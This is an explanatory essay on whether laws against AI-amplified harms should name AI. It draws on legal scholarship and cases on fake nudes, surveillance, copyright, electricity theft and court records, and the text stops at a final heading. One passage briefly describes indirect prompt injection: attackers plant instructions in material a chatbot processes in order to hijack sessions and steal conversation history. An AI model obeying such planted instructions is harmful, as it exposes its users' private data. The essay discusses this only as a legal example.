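# Technology-neutral and AI-specific rules for harms that AI makes worse

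## What is a technology-neutral rule, and when does AI amplify a harm rather than create one?

A technology-neutral rule forbids, requires or permits some conduct or outcome, whatever tool people use to bring it about. Lawmakers can instead write rules for a particular tool, such as AI. Courts faced the same choice with telegraphs and early motor cars, and AI has made it pressing because much of the harm people do with AI takes forms that the law already addressed, such as fraud, sexual humiliation, discrimination in hiring and price-fixing. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the principle that "Fraud is still fraud" to argue against most such lawmaking.

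### One act under two rules

A technology-neutral rule applies whatever technology someone uses, while a technology-specific rule applies only when someone uses a named technology or class of devices. A technology-specific rule is AI-specific if it is triggered by making, supplying or using AI. For example, a student might copy a classmate's photograph from social media, run it through an app that returns a fake nude, and post the result to a group chat. A legislature could prohibit anyone from sharing a sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, whether the image is genuine or fabricated. That rule would be technology-neutral because it would apply equally if the student had used scissors and a photocopier. If the legislature instead prohibited using an AI system to make or share such an image, the rule would be AI-specific.

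The student breaks both rules. Someone who makes the same picture with a photo editor breaks only the neutral one, though the classmate is just as humiliated. Lawyers would call the AI-specific rule under-inclusive, meaning that it doesn't cover all the conduct it is meant to prevent. A ban on every AI-made picture of a naked body would be over-inclusive, because it would also cover illustrations in anatomy textbooks. Australia's Productivity Commission (2025), which advises the government on economic policy, makes the same comparison between neutral and AI-specific rules for hiring. A legislature can forbid employers to discriminate against applicants, or it can forbid them only to use AI recklessly in a way that discriminates. The narrower wording leaves a loophole for employers who discriminate by other means.

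Neutral rules make up most of what lawyers call generally applicable law, which binds everyone whether or not they use AI. Dickinson is referring to the long-standing parts of this law: compensation for injuries, freedom of contract, due process, and ordinary criminal law.

### Neutral between what?

Few rules are entirely technology-specific or entirely technology-neutral. In *Structuring Techlaw*, a 2021 American law review article, Crootof and Ard give the example of a town that might ban AK-47s from a park, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people. Each version is less tied to a particular technology than the one before, and no obvious line separates the specific from the neutral. They also cite the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses for the view that no drafter can find words that are neutral towards every future technical variation.

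People who praise technology neutrality mean different things by it. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found several divergent senses of the term, two of which matter most here. A rule may apply regardless of which technology people use, or it may single out a technology but apply regardless of how anyone builds it.

The European Union's AI Act is AI-specific but broadly neutral between AI techniques. Its definition of an AI system covers both machine learning and older systems built on logic and coded knowledge. The Act gives up some of that neutrality by placing heavier duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold at which it presumes "systemic risk". During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to dividing general-purpose models into tiers, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate uses.

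The word "electronic" works in a similar way. A statute that accepts electronic signatures names a technology, but it can be neutral among typed names, scanned signatures and cryptographic keys. Such statutes usually rest on the idea of functional equivalence, which means the law treats a new method as equal to an old one when it serves the same purpose. For a signature, that purpose might be to show who agreed and that they meant to. Whether a law is technology-neutral therefore depends on which technologies are being compared.

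### Precision is a separate matter

A technology-neutral rule can be precise, so a legislature that wants certainty need not name a device. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour to illustrate a bright-line rule, one that fixes in advance what it forbids. The limit is the same for a sports car, a van and a vehicle with no human driver. A ban on careless driving, by contrast, is a standard, which leaves a court to judge afterwards whether the driving was careless.

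Crootof and Ard treat the two distinctions as independent, and real ordinances provide examples of the less expected combinations. One sets a night-time noise limit in decibels, which applies to trumpets and generators alike. Another, from Ossining, New York, names leaf blowers but requires only that people use them courteously.

| | Bright-line rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral | No noise above 50 decibels from 10 pm to 7 am | No careless driving |
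| Technology-specific | No AK-47s in the park | Use leaf blowers courteously and take reasonable steps to limit their impact |

The choice between columns mostly affects when somebody works out what the law requires. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) observes that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed a law is. A standard can list a dozen factors for the judge to weigh, and a rule can be a single number.

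An old law that is too vague sometimes needs a numerical limit or a more precise definition of the forbidden act, so vagueness alone does not justify a rule that names AI.

### What AI changes about an old harm

An amplified harm is one that existed before AI and that AI makes more frequent, more severe, cheaper to cause or harder to trace. The Productivity Commission thinks that few of AI's risks are wholly new. It says old problems such as faked imagery and the manipulation of public opinion have become far more significant because people can now do antisocial things much more cheaply and on a larger scale.

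"Cheaper and larger" covers several changes that can happen separately. Cost falls when a propagandist who used to pay writers to pose as ordinary citizens can generate their comments for almost nothing. The skill needed also falls, as it did for the student in the example, who never learned to retouch a photograph. Speed matters most when time is short, and LawAI gives the example of a faked video that goes viral in the last days of an election, too late for much of a response.

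The effect of scale is clearest in spear-phishing, where a criminal writes an email tailored to one victim, perhaps written as if from the victim's boss. A patient fraudster could always do this, but a language model lets the same fraudster do it to thousands of people at once. The usual example of realism is still the 2023 AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which showed how convincing image generators had become.

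Traceability differs from the other factors because it concerns what happens after the harm. The person behind a fake may be anonymous or abroad. In other cases, too many parties may be potentially responsible. If someone relies on false medical advice from a chatbot, the fault could lie with the developer who trained the model, the business that deployed it, the platform that spread the answer or the user who did not check it. While a fall in the skill required brings in new wrongdoers, a loss of traceability can put wrongdoers out of a court's reach without adding to their number.

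### Compared with what?

AI has made a harm worse if there is more of it than would be expected if nobody used AI. That expected level is the counterfactual, and only the excess over it counts as AI's contribution. The Productivity Commission advises regulators to make this comparison by asking whether AI raises the risk of serious harm above what is occurring, or is likely to occur, without AI.

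Some invented figures show why the wording matters. Suppose schools in one region recorded 400 fabricated nudes a year before the apps appeared and record 5,000 now, of which 4,900 came from AI. The tempting figure for AI's added harm is 4,900. But some of those students would have used a photo editor if they had had nothing better, so the count of AI-made images is too high. Subtracting the old total gives 4,600, which is also too high if the problem was growing anyway. If the best estimate for this year without AI is 450, the added harm is 5,000 − 450 = 4,550 images. (Even that counts images, and says nothing about whether a more realistic one does more damage.)

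The three figures are close here, but in other areas the comparison can reverse the conclusion. A hiring program that marks down some group of applicants harms them, but LawAI points out that the managers who would otherwise have read the applications have biases too. If the managers' biases are worse, applicants as a whole are better off with the program, even though it discriminates. That is not a defence for the employer under a conduct rule, and it should not be, though it does weaken the case for a special rule against the program.

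### Where amplifying shades into creating

LawAI's example of a harm that looks new is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a chatbot will process. Attackers have used it to take over a user's session and steal the conversation history. This attack couldn't exist without chatbots, but stealing private correspondence is an old wrong, so whether AI created this harm or amplified it depends on how abstractly one describes it. The phrase "fraud is still fraud" is persuasive partly because it is so abstract, since almost any harm is an old one if described generally enough.

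A more useful test is whether a rule written before AI, fairly applied, would cover the conduct and offer the victim a remedy. An older rule may well do both for the theft of a chat history. Older rules work less well where the quantity of incidents has changed what the harm is. One forged video injures the person in it, who can sue or complain to the police. But once forgeries are common, or people merely believe they are, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. This harms everyone who needs to rely on recordings, including people who were never the subject of a forgery, and a law about individual forgeries gives them no claim for it.

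Surveillance follows a similar pattern. Police officers could always try to identify a face from a book of photographs. By 2023, LawAI notes, American police had run nearly a million searches through the facial recognition company Clearview AI. As searches multiply, people at some point lose the ordinary expectation of being a stranger in a crowd, though it would be hard to say which search made the difference. In both cases AI amplifies an existing harm, but knowing this is little help in deciding whether the old remedy still fits.

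### The options open to a legislature

A legislature that sees AI making an existing harm worse has roughly six options. They appear below in order from least to most AI-specific, with fake nudes as the example throughout.

1. Apply existing law. Prosecutors charge the student under the harassment or intimate-image law already in force, and the courts decide whether it fits. Crootof and Ard report that legal actors overwhelmingly favour stretching old law over making new law. How far it stretches depends on the old words. In 1916 a federal court in Montana considered a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas, and held that it did not apply to an automobile.

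2. Clarify it. The legislature declares that the offence already covers fabricated images. California did something of this kind for privacy when it amended its Consumer Privacy Act to confirm that existing protections cover personal information in the output of AI systems. A clarification can mention AI by name and add nothing to anyone's duties.

3. Amend it neutrally. If the statute says "photograph", the new text says "image, however made". American copyright law has long had wording like this, covering copies made "by any method now known or later developed". Tennessee's ELVIS Act widened an artist's existing publicity rights so that they take in AI-generated voices.

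4. Raise the penalty for using AI. The offence stays the same for everyone, and the tool lengthens the sentence, much as a weapon does in robbery. Two people who do the same thing to the same victim then face different punishments, and the legislature owes an explanation of why the tool makes the act worse.

5. Create an AI offence. More than half of American states have made rules specifically for deceptive AI-generated campaign media, either requiring a disclaimer or banning distribution. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's versions, reasoning that laws so broad could chill parody and satire.

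6. Impose an upstream duty, which binds those who make, supply or host a tool, not the person who does harm with it. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible. Such duties help when the wrongdoer is out of reach. They are also blunt, because the same capability that produces the fake nude produces art, and a developer often cannot tell which a user has in mind.

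The order is only approximate, because a rule can be both upstream and neutral, such as a duty on every website to remove intimate images on request, however they were made. The options can also be combined. Even the Productivity Commission, which ranks AI-specific rules as a last resort, accepts that neutral law is sometimes not enough. For example, Australia requires imported car models to meet detailed design rules before anyone may drive them on its roads.

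Choosing sensibly among the six requires a gap analysis, a review of whether existing law covers the harm, both as written and as enforced. Enforcement is easy to forget. If the classmate's complaint went nowhere because the police had no time for it, they will have no time for complaints under a new offence either.

Sunset clauses and preemption also affect how long a rule lasts. A legislature unsure of its forecast can add a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, federal law can also preempt, or displace, state law. If Congress preempted state rules on AI but spared generally applicable law, a state's ban on sharing sexual images without consent would survive, but its ban on using AI to make them might not.

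## Why do many lawyers prefer rules that name no technology, and what do critics answer?

Crootof and Ard describe lawyers' habit of stretching old law before making new law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, gave a well-known defence of this habit in 1996, when he told a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such field.

### The law of the horse

Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, compared cyberlaw to a course on the law of the horse. Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. A student who read them all would still understand little about contract or injury law, because the principles that settle those cases apply equally to other animals and goods. Easterbrook advised developing sound general law, here intellectual property law, and then applying it to computer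 networks.

He also based his argument on how little lawyers, himself included, knew about technology. He thought their predictions about it were usually wrong, and that what he knew about cyberspace would be outdated in five years, "if not five months". He pointed out that American courts still could not say how many journal articles a researcher could legally photocopy, even though the photocopier was a simple machine that everybody understood. He thought they were unlikely to do better with computers, which changed much faster.

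Computers made copying cheaper, as Gutenberg's movable type had, and cheap copying tempts more people to infringe. Easterbrook accepted that this might justify more prosecutors, but argued that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". On this view, if a wrong becomes ten times cheaper to commit, the government should change its enforcement budget and leave the definition of the wrong alone.

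Easterbrook supported some new rules. He wanted Congress to settle whether sending a work over a network counts as distributing it. He also wanted property rights in domain names. The names went to whoever asked first, so a visitor to clinton96.org found a satire of the president's campaign. A right in domain names is highly technology-specific, though Easterbrook saw it as bringing the internet under ordinary property law.

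Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience, published a full answer about three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). His first example was a ban on selling pornography to children. The ban works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. A website's owner could not see this, so a ban with the same wording did much less online. Lessig argued that this happened because law is only one of four constraints on behaviour. Social norms, prices and what he called architecture (walls and distance in a town, code on a network) also limit what people do, and lawmakers rely on them without noticing. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, makes a similar point using Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel's phrase "imagined regulatory scene", which means the setting that people picture when they argue about a policy.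 New uses of technology can alter that setting.

Lessig's discussion of spam comes closest to Easterbrook's point about cost. In the late 1990s a hundred dollars bought ten million email addresses, and the design of email let spammers send through other people's servers. Network managers responded with private blacklists, but these also blocked innocent senders. In late 1998 one list stopped mail from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reaching Hewlett-Packard. Lessig thought the law could do better by restoring the cost that the code had removed, either by applying the law of trespass or by requiring senders to label spam. A labelling rule would have been specific to email, but trespass is an old wrong that names no technology. So even if Lessig was right that code had changed the problem, the remedy didn't have to name the technology.

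In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig claims only that cyberspace taught something general about the limits of law. This is narrower than the claim people sometimes credit him with, that every new technology deserves its own field of law. Leenes (2019), in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, thinks Andrew Murray and others are probably right that Lessig never rebutted Easterbrook's main charges and instead pleaded special circumstances. That criticism seems fair when applied to law-school courses. But Lessig's shopkeeper example is a real difficulty for legislators, because it means that a rule can stop working even if they leave it unchanged.

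### What neutrality is supposed to achieve

Reed identified three different aims that lead people to defend neutral rules: making laws last, treating online and offline conduct as equivalent, and encouraging people to develop and adopt the technology in question. These aims can conflict, because a government that wants people to take up a new device may have to favour it over its rivals instead of treating them equally.

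*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) is mainly about how to draft rules for information and communications technology (ICT). General wording tends to last longer, but it tells people less about what they may do today. Koops therefore recommends that legislators make rules as general about technology as they can while keeping adequate legal certainty. How general a rule can be depends on its purpose, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the courts have for interpretation. A legislature can also combine general and concrete rules, for example by putting a general duty in the statute, setting concrete rules under it and reviewing both periodically.

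Koops describes technology neutrality as a matter of degree, but many of its supporters treat it as a principle. They defend it mainly with four arguments.

### Laws that last

The simplest argument is that technology changes faster than legislatures can act. Duke University Libraries' *Coming clean on technological neutrality* defends neutral copyright law as a way to avoid large-scale changes each time a technology such as the player piano, the radio or the video recorder appears. The post relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying, to keep the old rules flexible.

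Paul Ohm, a law professor and the main critic of neutral drafting in surveillance law, wrote in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010) that a law can outlast the reasons for it. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could lawfully tap. Legislators had heard evidence about digital telephone switches and were worried about them, but they wrote the duty in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, at the Justice Department's request, extended the duty to broadband and internet calls. Libraries and universities objected that they might have to build surveillance backdoors into their networks, but they lost in court. Ohm objects that Congress had hardly considered the internet when it passed the law.

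A supporter of neutral drafting can reply that the Commission made the extension through a proceeding in which opponents were heard, and that a court reviewed the result. That is a fair amount of scrutiny, although none of it came from elected legislators. A statute limited to telephone switches would also have left the police unable to insist on access as people moved their calls to the internet. Whether that would have been bad is a question about surveillance, which the drafting style settles only by default.

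### No loopholes

A rule that names a tool invites people to switch tools. The Cato Institute's *Kerr defends third party doctrine* reports a version of this argument by Orin Kerr, a scholar of criminal procedure. Under the third-party doctrine, the American constitution does not protect information that people have handed to someone else, such as the numbers they dial through a phone company. Kerr defended the doctrine partly because it is neutral, so criminals cannot upset the balance between security and privacy by picking up a new technology. (The Cato post itself disagrees with Kerr.)

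Critics usually object that neutral wording closes gaps by covering too much. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), as Ohm recounts, a federal appeals court held that the definition of a computer in American computer-crime law covered mobile phones, iPods and "every wireless base station in the corner coffee shop". Judge Easterbrook, writing for the court, defended general statutes by arguing that legislators know each year will bring new developments.

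But over-inclusion depends more on what a rule describes than on how general its wording is. The definition in *Mitra* describes machines by function (anything that processes data at high speed), so the law covers more objects as more of them gain that function. A rule about conduct, such as a ban on deceiving people out of their money, grows only if more people do the forbidden thing, so it does not become broader when telephones acquire processors.

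### Equal treatment for rival technologies

Treating two technologies differently when they do the same job also seems arbitrary. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 distinguished between messages sent by radio and by wire. As a result, by the 2000s American agencies faced significant procedural hurdles to monitoring a foreigner abroad if the calls travelled by fibre-optic cable, and almost none if they went by satellite. Officials told Congress that the distinction had become absurd. Congress removed it for some cases in a 2007 act that expired after six months, and then more permanently in 2008.

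Ohm replies that things should be treated alike only if they are alike, and that someone has to check whether they are. The officials' case depended on the claim that almost all transoceanic calls in 1978 went by satellite. Two civil liberties advocates, Kate Martin and Lisa Graves, told Congress this was wrong, and David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called it exaggerated, because undersea cables also carried a large share. If they were right, Congress may have had good reasons in 1978 for treating wire and radio differently. Ohm did not establish which side was correct, but he suspects that Congress failed to press the question because neutrality already seemed the obvious answer.

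Ohm makes a similar point about laptops at the border, where American officials may search luggage without suspicion. Nathan Sales, another law professor, argued that a "principle of technological neutrality" requires the same rule for laptops and pads of paper. Civil liberties groups answered that a laptop holds so much of a person's life that it is more like a home. Ohm thinks the comparison between laptops and paper should be the entire analysis, and that adding neutrality as a further reason counts the same consideration twice. The only principle he would accept is "Treat similar technologies alike and differing technologies differently".

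This argument is logically sound, but it leaves out who makes the comparison. Interest groups lobby for specific rules that benefit themselves, not their competitors. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, describes the technology-specific parts of American copyright law as hard to understand and so narrowly tailored that they give courts almost no guidance on later inventions. If lawmakers presume that wording should be neutral, lobbyists at least have to explain why one device needs its own clause.

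### Case law that courts have already tested

Judges have spent generations working out what counts as theft, fraud or negligence, and anyone who writes a new offence gives up some of that work. Leenes values general principles because they make law coherent, and therefore easier to understand and more certain. But an old concept may not fit new facts, and a court may have to stretch it to reach the right result. Linford replies that courts reason by analogy in almost every case, whether or not it involves technology. In early cases of electricity theft, courts in one country stretched the concept of theft to cover it, and courts in another refused.

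### Two ways to punish the theft of electricity

In 1896 and again in 1899, Germany's highest ordinary court, the Reichsgericht, held that tapping someone else's electric current was not theft. The criminal code defined theft as taking another person's movable thing. The judges understood a thing to be a physical object and did not accept that electricity was one. They also could not punish the act by analogy, because people are entitled to know from the text of the law what is a crime. The legislature had to fill the gap, and did so in April 1900 with a short statute on drawing off electrical energy.

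In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a dentist in The Hague had stolen electricity by tampering with his meter. The theft provision in the Dutch code covered taking away "goods", which lawyers had always understood as objects that a thief could carry off. According to Leenes, the court looked to the provision's purpose, which was to protect people's assets. The court treated electricity as a good because electricity had value and people could control, transfer and store it. Scholars were divided, and some objected that the court had violated the rule against punishing people for acts that the law does not clearly forbid.

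The German approach left a gap of more than three years in which tapping current was not theft. The statute also covered only current taken through a conductor not meant for regular supply, so a customer who used the proper wires and just interfered with the meter, as the dentist did, seems to fall outside its wording. Prosecutors would have had to try fraud or some other offence.

The Dutch approach avoided any gap, but its costs came later, as prosecutors asked courts to treat one intangible after another as a good.

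| Year | What the defendant obtained | Was it a "good"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Electricity | Yes | It has value, and people can control and transfer it |
| 1982 | Money credited to the wrong bank account | Yes | It has value, and it can only be spent once |
| 1983 | Source code on a stolen disk pack | Yes | An appeal court followed the earlier reasoning |
| 1995 | A PIN code, extorted from a robbery victim | No | The victim still had the code |
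| 1996 | Copied computer files | No | The owner still had the originals |
| 2012 | An amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape | Yes | They have value, and only one player can hold them |

The analogy worked as long as the thief gained what the owner lost, which is much of what makes theft wrong. It failed for data, because someone can copy a file and leave the original where it was. In 1993 the Dutch legislature had to amend the offence of extortion to cover information with monetary value. Dutch courts now have to decide, for each new kind of data, whether it is more like electricity or a copied file.

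Neither country's experience proves that one method is better. Germany got a clear answer sooner, but it covered only electricity. The Dutch concept was flexible, and about ninety years of litigation over its limits followed. The table suggests that an old rule can usually be stretched safely to cover a new technology if the feature that made the conduct wrong is still present, even if the physical details are completely different.

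### Ohm's case for letting laws expire

Ohm criticises neutrality and argues that surveillance statutes should often name the technology. His main example is a law on devices that record whom people call. From 1986 it applied to "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act replaced those words with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which covers the internet and any later technology.

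A common defence of technology-neutral wording is that Congress doesn't understand technology and should leave the details to experts. Ohm answers that in surveillance law this gives power to the White House, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, which have an interest in collecting more data. He cites the FBI's wiretapping abuses under J. Edgar Hoover and the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring after 2001. If the law covers only telephones, officials who want to watch internet traffic have to come back to Congress and explain why. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. It takes effect when people stop using the old device, rather than on an arbitrary date like an ordinary sunset clause.

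One obvious worry is that if the statute lapses and nothing has replaced it yet, the agencies might be free to do anything, or unable to do anything. Ohm answers that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, fills the gap as a background rule. Until 1967 the Supreme Court applied even that rule in a technology-specific way. It allowed police to press a listening device against a wall but not to push a microphone into the building, a distinction that led one appeals court to complain about measuring rights in "fractions of inches". Since then the Court has asked whether the police have invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, whatever equipment they used.

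Ohm sees a benefit in the vagueness of this test. Government lawyers can rarely be sure that a new method is lawful, so they have reason to proceed carefully until Congress acts. They may do so, but the warrantless monitoring he cites took place under the same test. Ohm also admits to the "seeming irony" that Congress could not safely pass technology-specific laws without neutral background rules.

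### Copyright for machines that nobody has built

Unlike surveillance law, which gives powers to the state, copyright law mostly regulates private parties. The main objection to neutral wording there is that legislators cannot foresee what it will cover. Greenberg (2016) argued in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* that by choosing open-ended wording for the American Copyright Act of 1976, Congress had decided how the law would treat machines it could not imagine. As Linford summarises the argument, legislators can foresee a sharper plough but not the combustion engine. They therefore cannot know whether applying the old rights to a new invention will help authors or merely burden the inventor and the public. Film studios, for instance, fought the home video recorder but later earned a large part of their income from videocassettes.

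Greenberg also thought that neutral laws become less certain with age. He borrowed an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule that says "no vehicles in the park". The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers pushchairs, or an ambulance in an emergency. Every new vehicle-like invention, such as the drone, adds to these doubtful cases, which Hart called the penumbra of the rule. Meanwhile, legislators leave their neutral statute alone because they believe it won't need updating. "No skateboards in the park" would be clearer. It would also need updating more often, which Greenberg counted as an advantage.

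Finally, he argued that such rules only appear neutral. If copyright automatically covers each new way of using a work, the owners of existing businesses start with a claim on whatever comes next.

Greenberg proposed replacing copyright's present list of rights with a single right to exploit a work economically, in categories of technology that Congress would define. An agency would decide whether a new device was equivalent to one already covered. If it wasn't, its maker would usually pay a fee set by the agency, and the copyright owner could not shut the device down. Greenberg called this technological discrimination.

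Linford agreed with most of Greenberg's criticism of technology-neutral rules but doubted that technology-specific rules would fix the problems. A ban on skateboards has doubtful cases too, since someone must decide whether it covers a Segway or a hoverboard. Several defined categories would create several unclear boundaries instead of one, and copyright owners might have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had any rights. Linford answered the charge that neutrality is a pretence by saying that Congress meant copyright to cover new technology. That choice favours some people over others, but it applies to every technology equally, which is all that neutrality means. Linford also saw a tension in Greenberg's argument, because Congress would not have passed so many special provisions for particular technologies if neutral wording had lulled it into doing nothing.

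A court that finds infringement can order the defendant to stop, which may destroy a useful service, or it can award money. Linford kept the idea of a fee, suggesting that judges could sometimes let the service continue in return for continuing payments. That would ease Greenberg's problem without changing the statute, because the definition of infringement would stay neutral and judges would fit the remedy to the particular technology.

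### Aereo

The clearest test of neutral copyright wording reached the Supreme Court in 2014. Anderson's *Free to Pay a Fee for Something Free* explains that from 2012 a New York company called Aereo let subscribers watch ordinary broadcast television on their phones and tablets. The broadcasts were free to anyone with an aerial. But a copyright owner has the exclusive right to perform the work publicly, which under the Act includes transmitting it to the public by any device or process. Cable companies that retransmit broadcasts therefore pay a fee set by the government.

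Aereo had designed its system to avoid this right, even though this made the engineering wasteful. It installed banks of tiny antennas and assigned one to each subscriber who was watching. Each antenna picked up a separate signal, which Aereo sent to that subscriber alone. The company argued that a thousand people watching the same match were receiving a thousand private transmissions, so it was sending nothing to "the public".

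The Court ruled against Aereo by six to three. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, looked at the service from outside. He reasoned that the differences in equipment did not matter because Aereo had the same commercial aims as a cable company and gave its customers much the same experience. Justice Scalia, in dissent, looked at how the system worked. Subscribers chose what to watch and the equipment responded, so in his view Aereo did not perform the programmes. Linford remarks that neither judge seems to have recognised this difference in perspective.

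Greenberg saw a further problem with neutral statutes: they do not tell a judge whether to examine what a machine does or how it does it, and that choice can decide the case. Scholars have defended both approaches. Adler, in *Curing Cablevision Prescribing a Functional Solution to a Technical Astigmatism*, complained that judges in a string of copyright cases had restricted technologies because of how they worked rather than what they did. Sag, in *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect*, thought the technical details should count, because Congress gave copyright owners control over six particular acts and not over every use of a work. Aereo avoided public performance only by making thousands of individual copies, and the broadcasters could have relied on their separate right over copying.

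Analogies did not settle the matter either. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, points out that Aereo resembled both a cable company and a video recorder, which people may lawfully use to record programmes at home. Both comparisons were reasonable, but the supporters of each assumed the conclusion they wanted.

After the ruling, Aereo tried to pay the cable companies' licence fee. The Copyright Office refused because it considered that the cable licence did not cover retransmission over the internet. Aereo had infringed because it resembled a cable company, yet it could not get a cable company's licence, and it filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. The technology-neutral part of the Act applied to a machine that Congress never imagined, as its drafters intended, but the technology-specific part did not apply to it.

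Linford blames some of the faults Greenberg found on judges who do not apply neutral law faithfully. This is partly right, since a judge who asks whether a service looks like cable television is already reasoning about particular technologies. But neutral wording did not make Aereo an easy case. The company's lawyers had a reasonable reading of the text, and three justices accepted that Aereo had not performed anything.

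### The same words can impose different burdens

Craig objects to one common understanding of neutrality, which she calls technology blindness. The Canadian Supreme Court's decision in *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015) illustrates it. Broadcasters had always made a few incidental copies when putting a programme on air, and digital equipment makes many more. Canadian law gives copyright owners control over reproduction, a term that names no technology, and the majority held that every incidental copy was a reproduction. A broadcaster who bought more modern equipment could therefore owe payment for the additional copies, even though the audience saw the same programme.

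Craig finds three versions of neutrality in Canadian judgments. Under the restrictive version, courts simply apply the words of the statute to whatever the new machine does. Under the intermediate version, they try to give a new technology the same legal result as an old one that does the same job. Under the expansive version, which Craig prefers, they work out what balance the law was meant to strike between authors and the public, and adjust the rules to keep it.

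In a 2012 case about downloaded video games that contained music, the majority took the expansive view. It described the internet as a "technological taxi" that delivers the same copy a customer might buy in a shop, and refused to require an extra payment for delivery. Justice Rothstein replied in dissent that taxis "need not give free rides", meaning that internet delivery could require its own payment.

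Craig argues that Greenberg's criticisms apply to the restrictive version and, to a significant degree, the intermediate one. She thinks they don't apply to the expansive version, because judges who use it are supposed to notice when a new technology has upset the old balance. To the objection that this is too vague to decide anything, she answers that legal principles rarely dictate results, and that this one at least makes judges ask the right question.

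That may satisfy a judge who has a purpose to interpret and a dispute to resolve, but it helps a legislature less, because a legislature has to choose the words. Craig accepts that a neutral law in her sense may need to respond "in technologically specific ways". Neutrality then describes the result lawmakers want, and whether to name the technology is a practical question about how to reach it.

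### When the harm is an old one

Most of these disputes concern copying and surveillance, which can be useful or harmful. The balance of the arguments changes for conduct that almost nobody defends.

The argument about loopholes is stronger for fake nudes, because someone set on making one will look for a program that falls outside the statutory definition. A rule that describes the conduct is also less likely to ban too much here, because few people have an innocent reason to share a sexual image of someone without that person's consent.

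For the same reason, Greenberg's point about foresight is much weaker here. A future copying machine may do more good than harm, so a legislature takes a risk by regulating it in advance. Defrauding pensioners is unlikely to become beneficial, whatever is invented. But the difficulty returns when lawmakers place duties on the people who make or host a tool, because the tool usually has legitimate uses too, and it is hard to predict what would be lost by restricting it.

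Ohm's technology sunset works poorly for prohibitions. Officials who want a surveillance power have a reason to return to Congress when it expires, but wrongdoers have every reason to keep quiet when a prohibition expires or fails to cover a new method. Their victims have to wait for the legislature to act, as German electricity companies did until 1900. Ohm's point about background rules does apply to prohibitions. If a neutral prohibition is already in force, a legislature can add a technology-specific rule and let that rule lapse later without leaving people unprotected.

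Longevity and tested case law are good reasons to define the wrong without naming a technology. They give much less reason to think that the rest of the system still works, including the penalties, the number of investigators and the assumption that somebody can find the offender. Easterbrook's remedy for cheaper copying was to hire more prosecutors. That could be enough if offences rise modestly and the police can still identify the offenders. It looks much less adequate against Lessig's spammer, who paid a thousandth of a cent per address and could send through other people's servers.

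## Why might more of an old harm call for a different kind of rule?

Postage once limited how many strangers a swindler could write to. No legislature had set the price of a stamp for that purpose, but people who drafted fraud laws could take the limit for granted. The spammer Lessig describes paid almost nothing per message. The wording of the law against fraud had not changed, but the law protected people less well without the limit that postage had imposed.

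### Restraints that nobody enacted

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, built on Lessig's idea that physical and technical barriers regulate behaviour alongside the law. Some barriers, such as fences, are put up to keep people out. Surden was more interested in what he called latent structural constraints, which are practical difficulties that nobody designed as a restraint but that make an activity too laborious to do widely.

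Surden's main example is the paper court record. Court files are public, and they often contain social security numbers and financial details. Someone who wanted those details once had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through perhaps thousands of pages, and hardly anyone did. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, the people named in them lost most of their privacy, although no legislature had voted to remove it. Surden compares the effect to the repeal of a privacy law.

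The absence of a rule about some conduct is therefore weak evidence that legislators approved of it, since they may never have thought about something that hardly ever happened. Surden suggests that policymakers look at a new technology, list what it makes easier, and ask what the earlier difficulty was preventing. He tried this on radio tags that shops can attach to goods and read from several feet away. The tags make it easier to learn what is inside a closed container, so the contents of a briefcase become less private. The same exercise for image generators would have pointed to fake nudes fairly quickly, because the generators reduce the skill needed to make a convincing picture.

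Cheap technology sometimes exposes a gap in the law by making it easy to do something the law does not forbid, such as reading court files. In other cases the law already forbids the conduct, and cost only kept offences rare. Copyright statutes, for example, banned unauthorised copying when duplicating equipment was still too expensive for most people. Easterbrook's claim that a change in cost does not call for a change in the substance of the law is plausible for copyright, but much less so for court records, because the law had no rule against reading them.

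Even there, a legislature does not have to name the technology. It could require courts to remove social security numbers from documents before publishing them, on paper or online. Surden also warns against simply recreating the old obstacle. The labour of searching paper files held back both identity thieves and people with good reasons to look, so a new law should aim only at the harmful uses.

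### Four weeks behind a suspect's car

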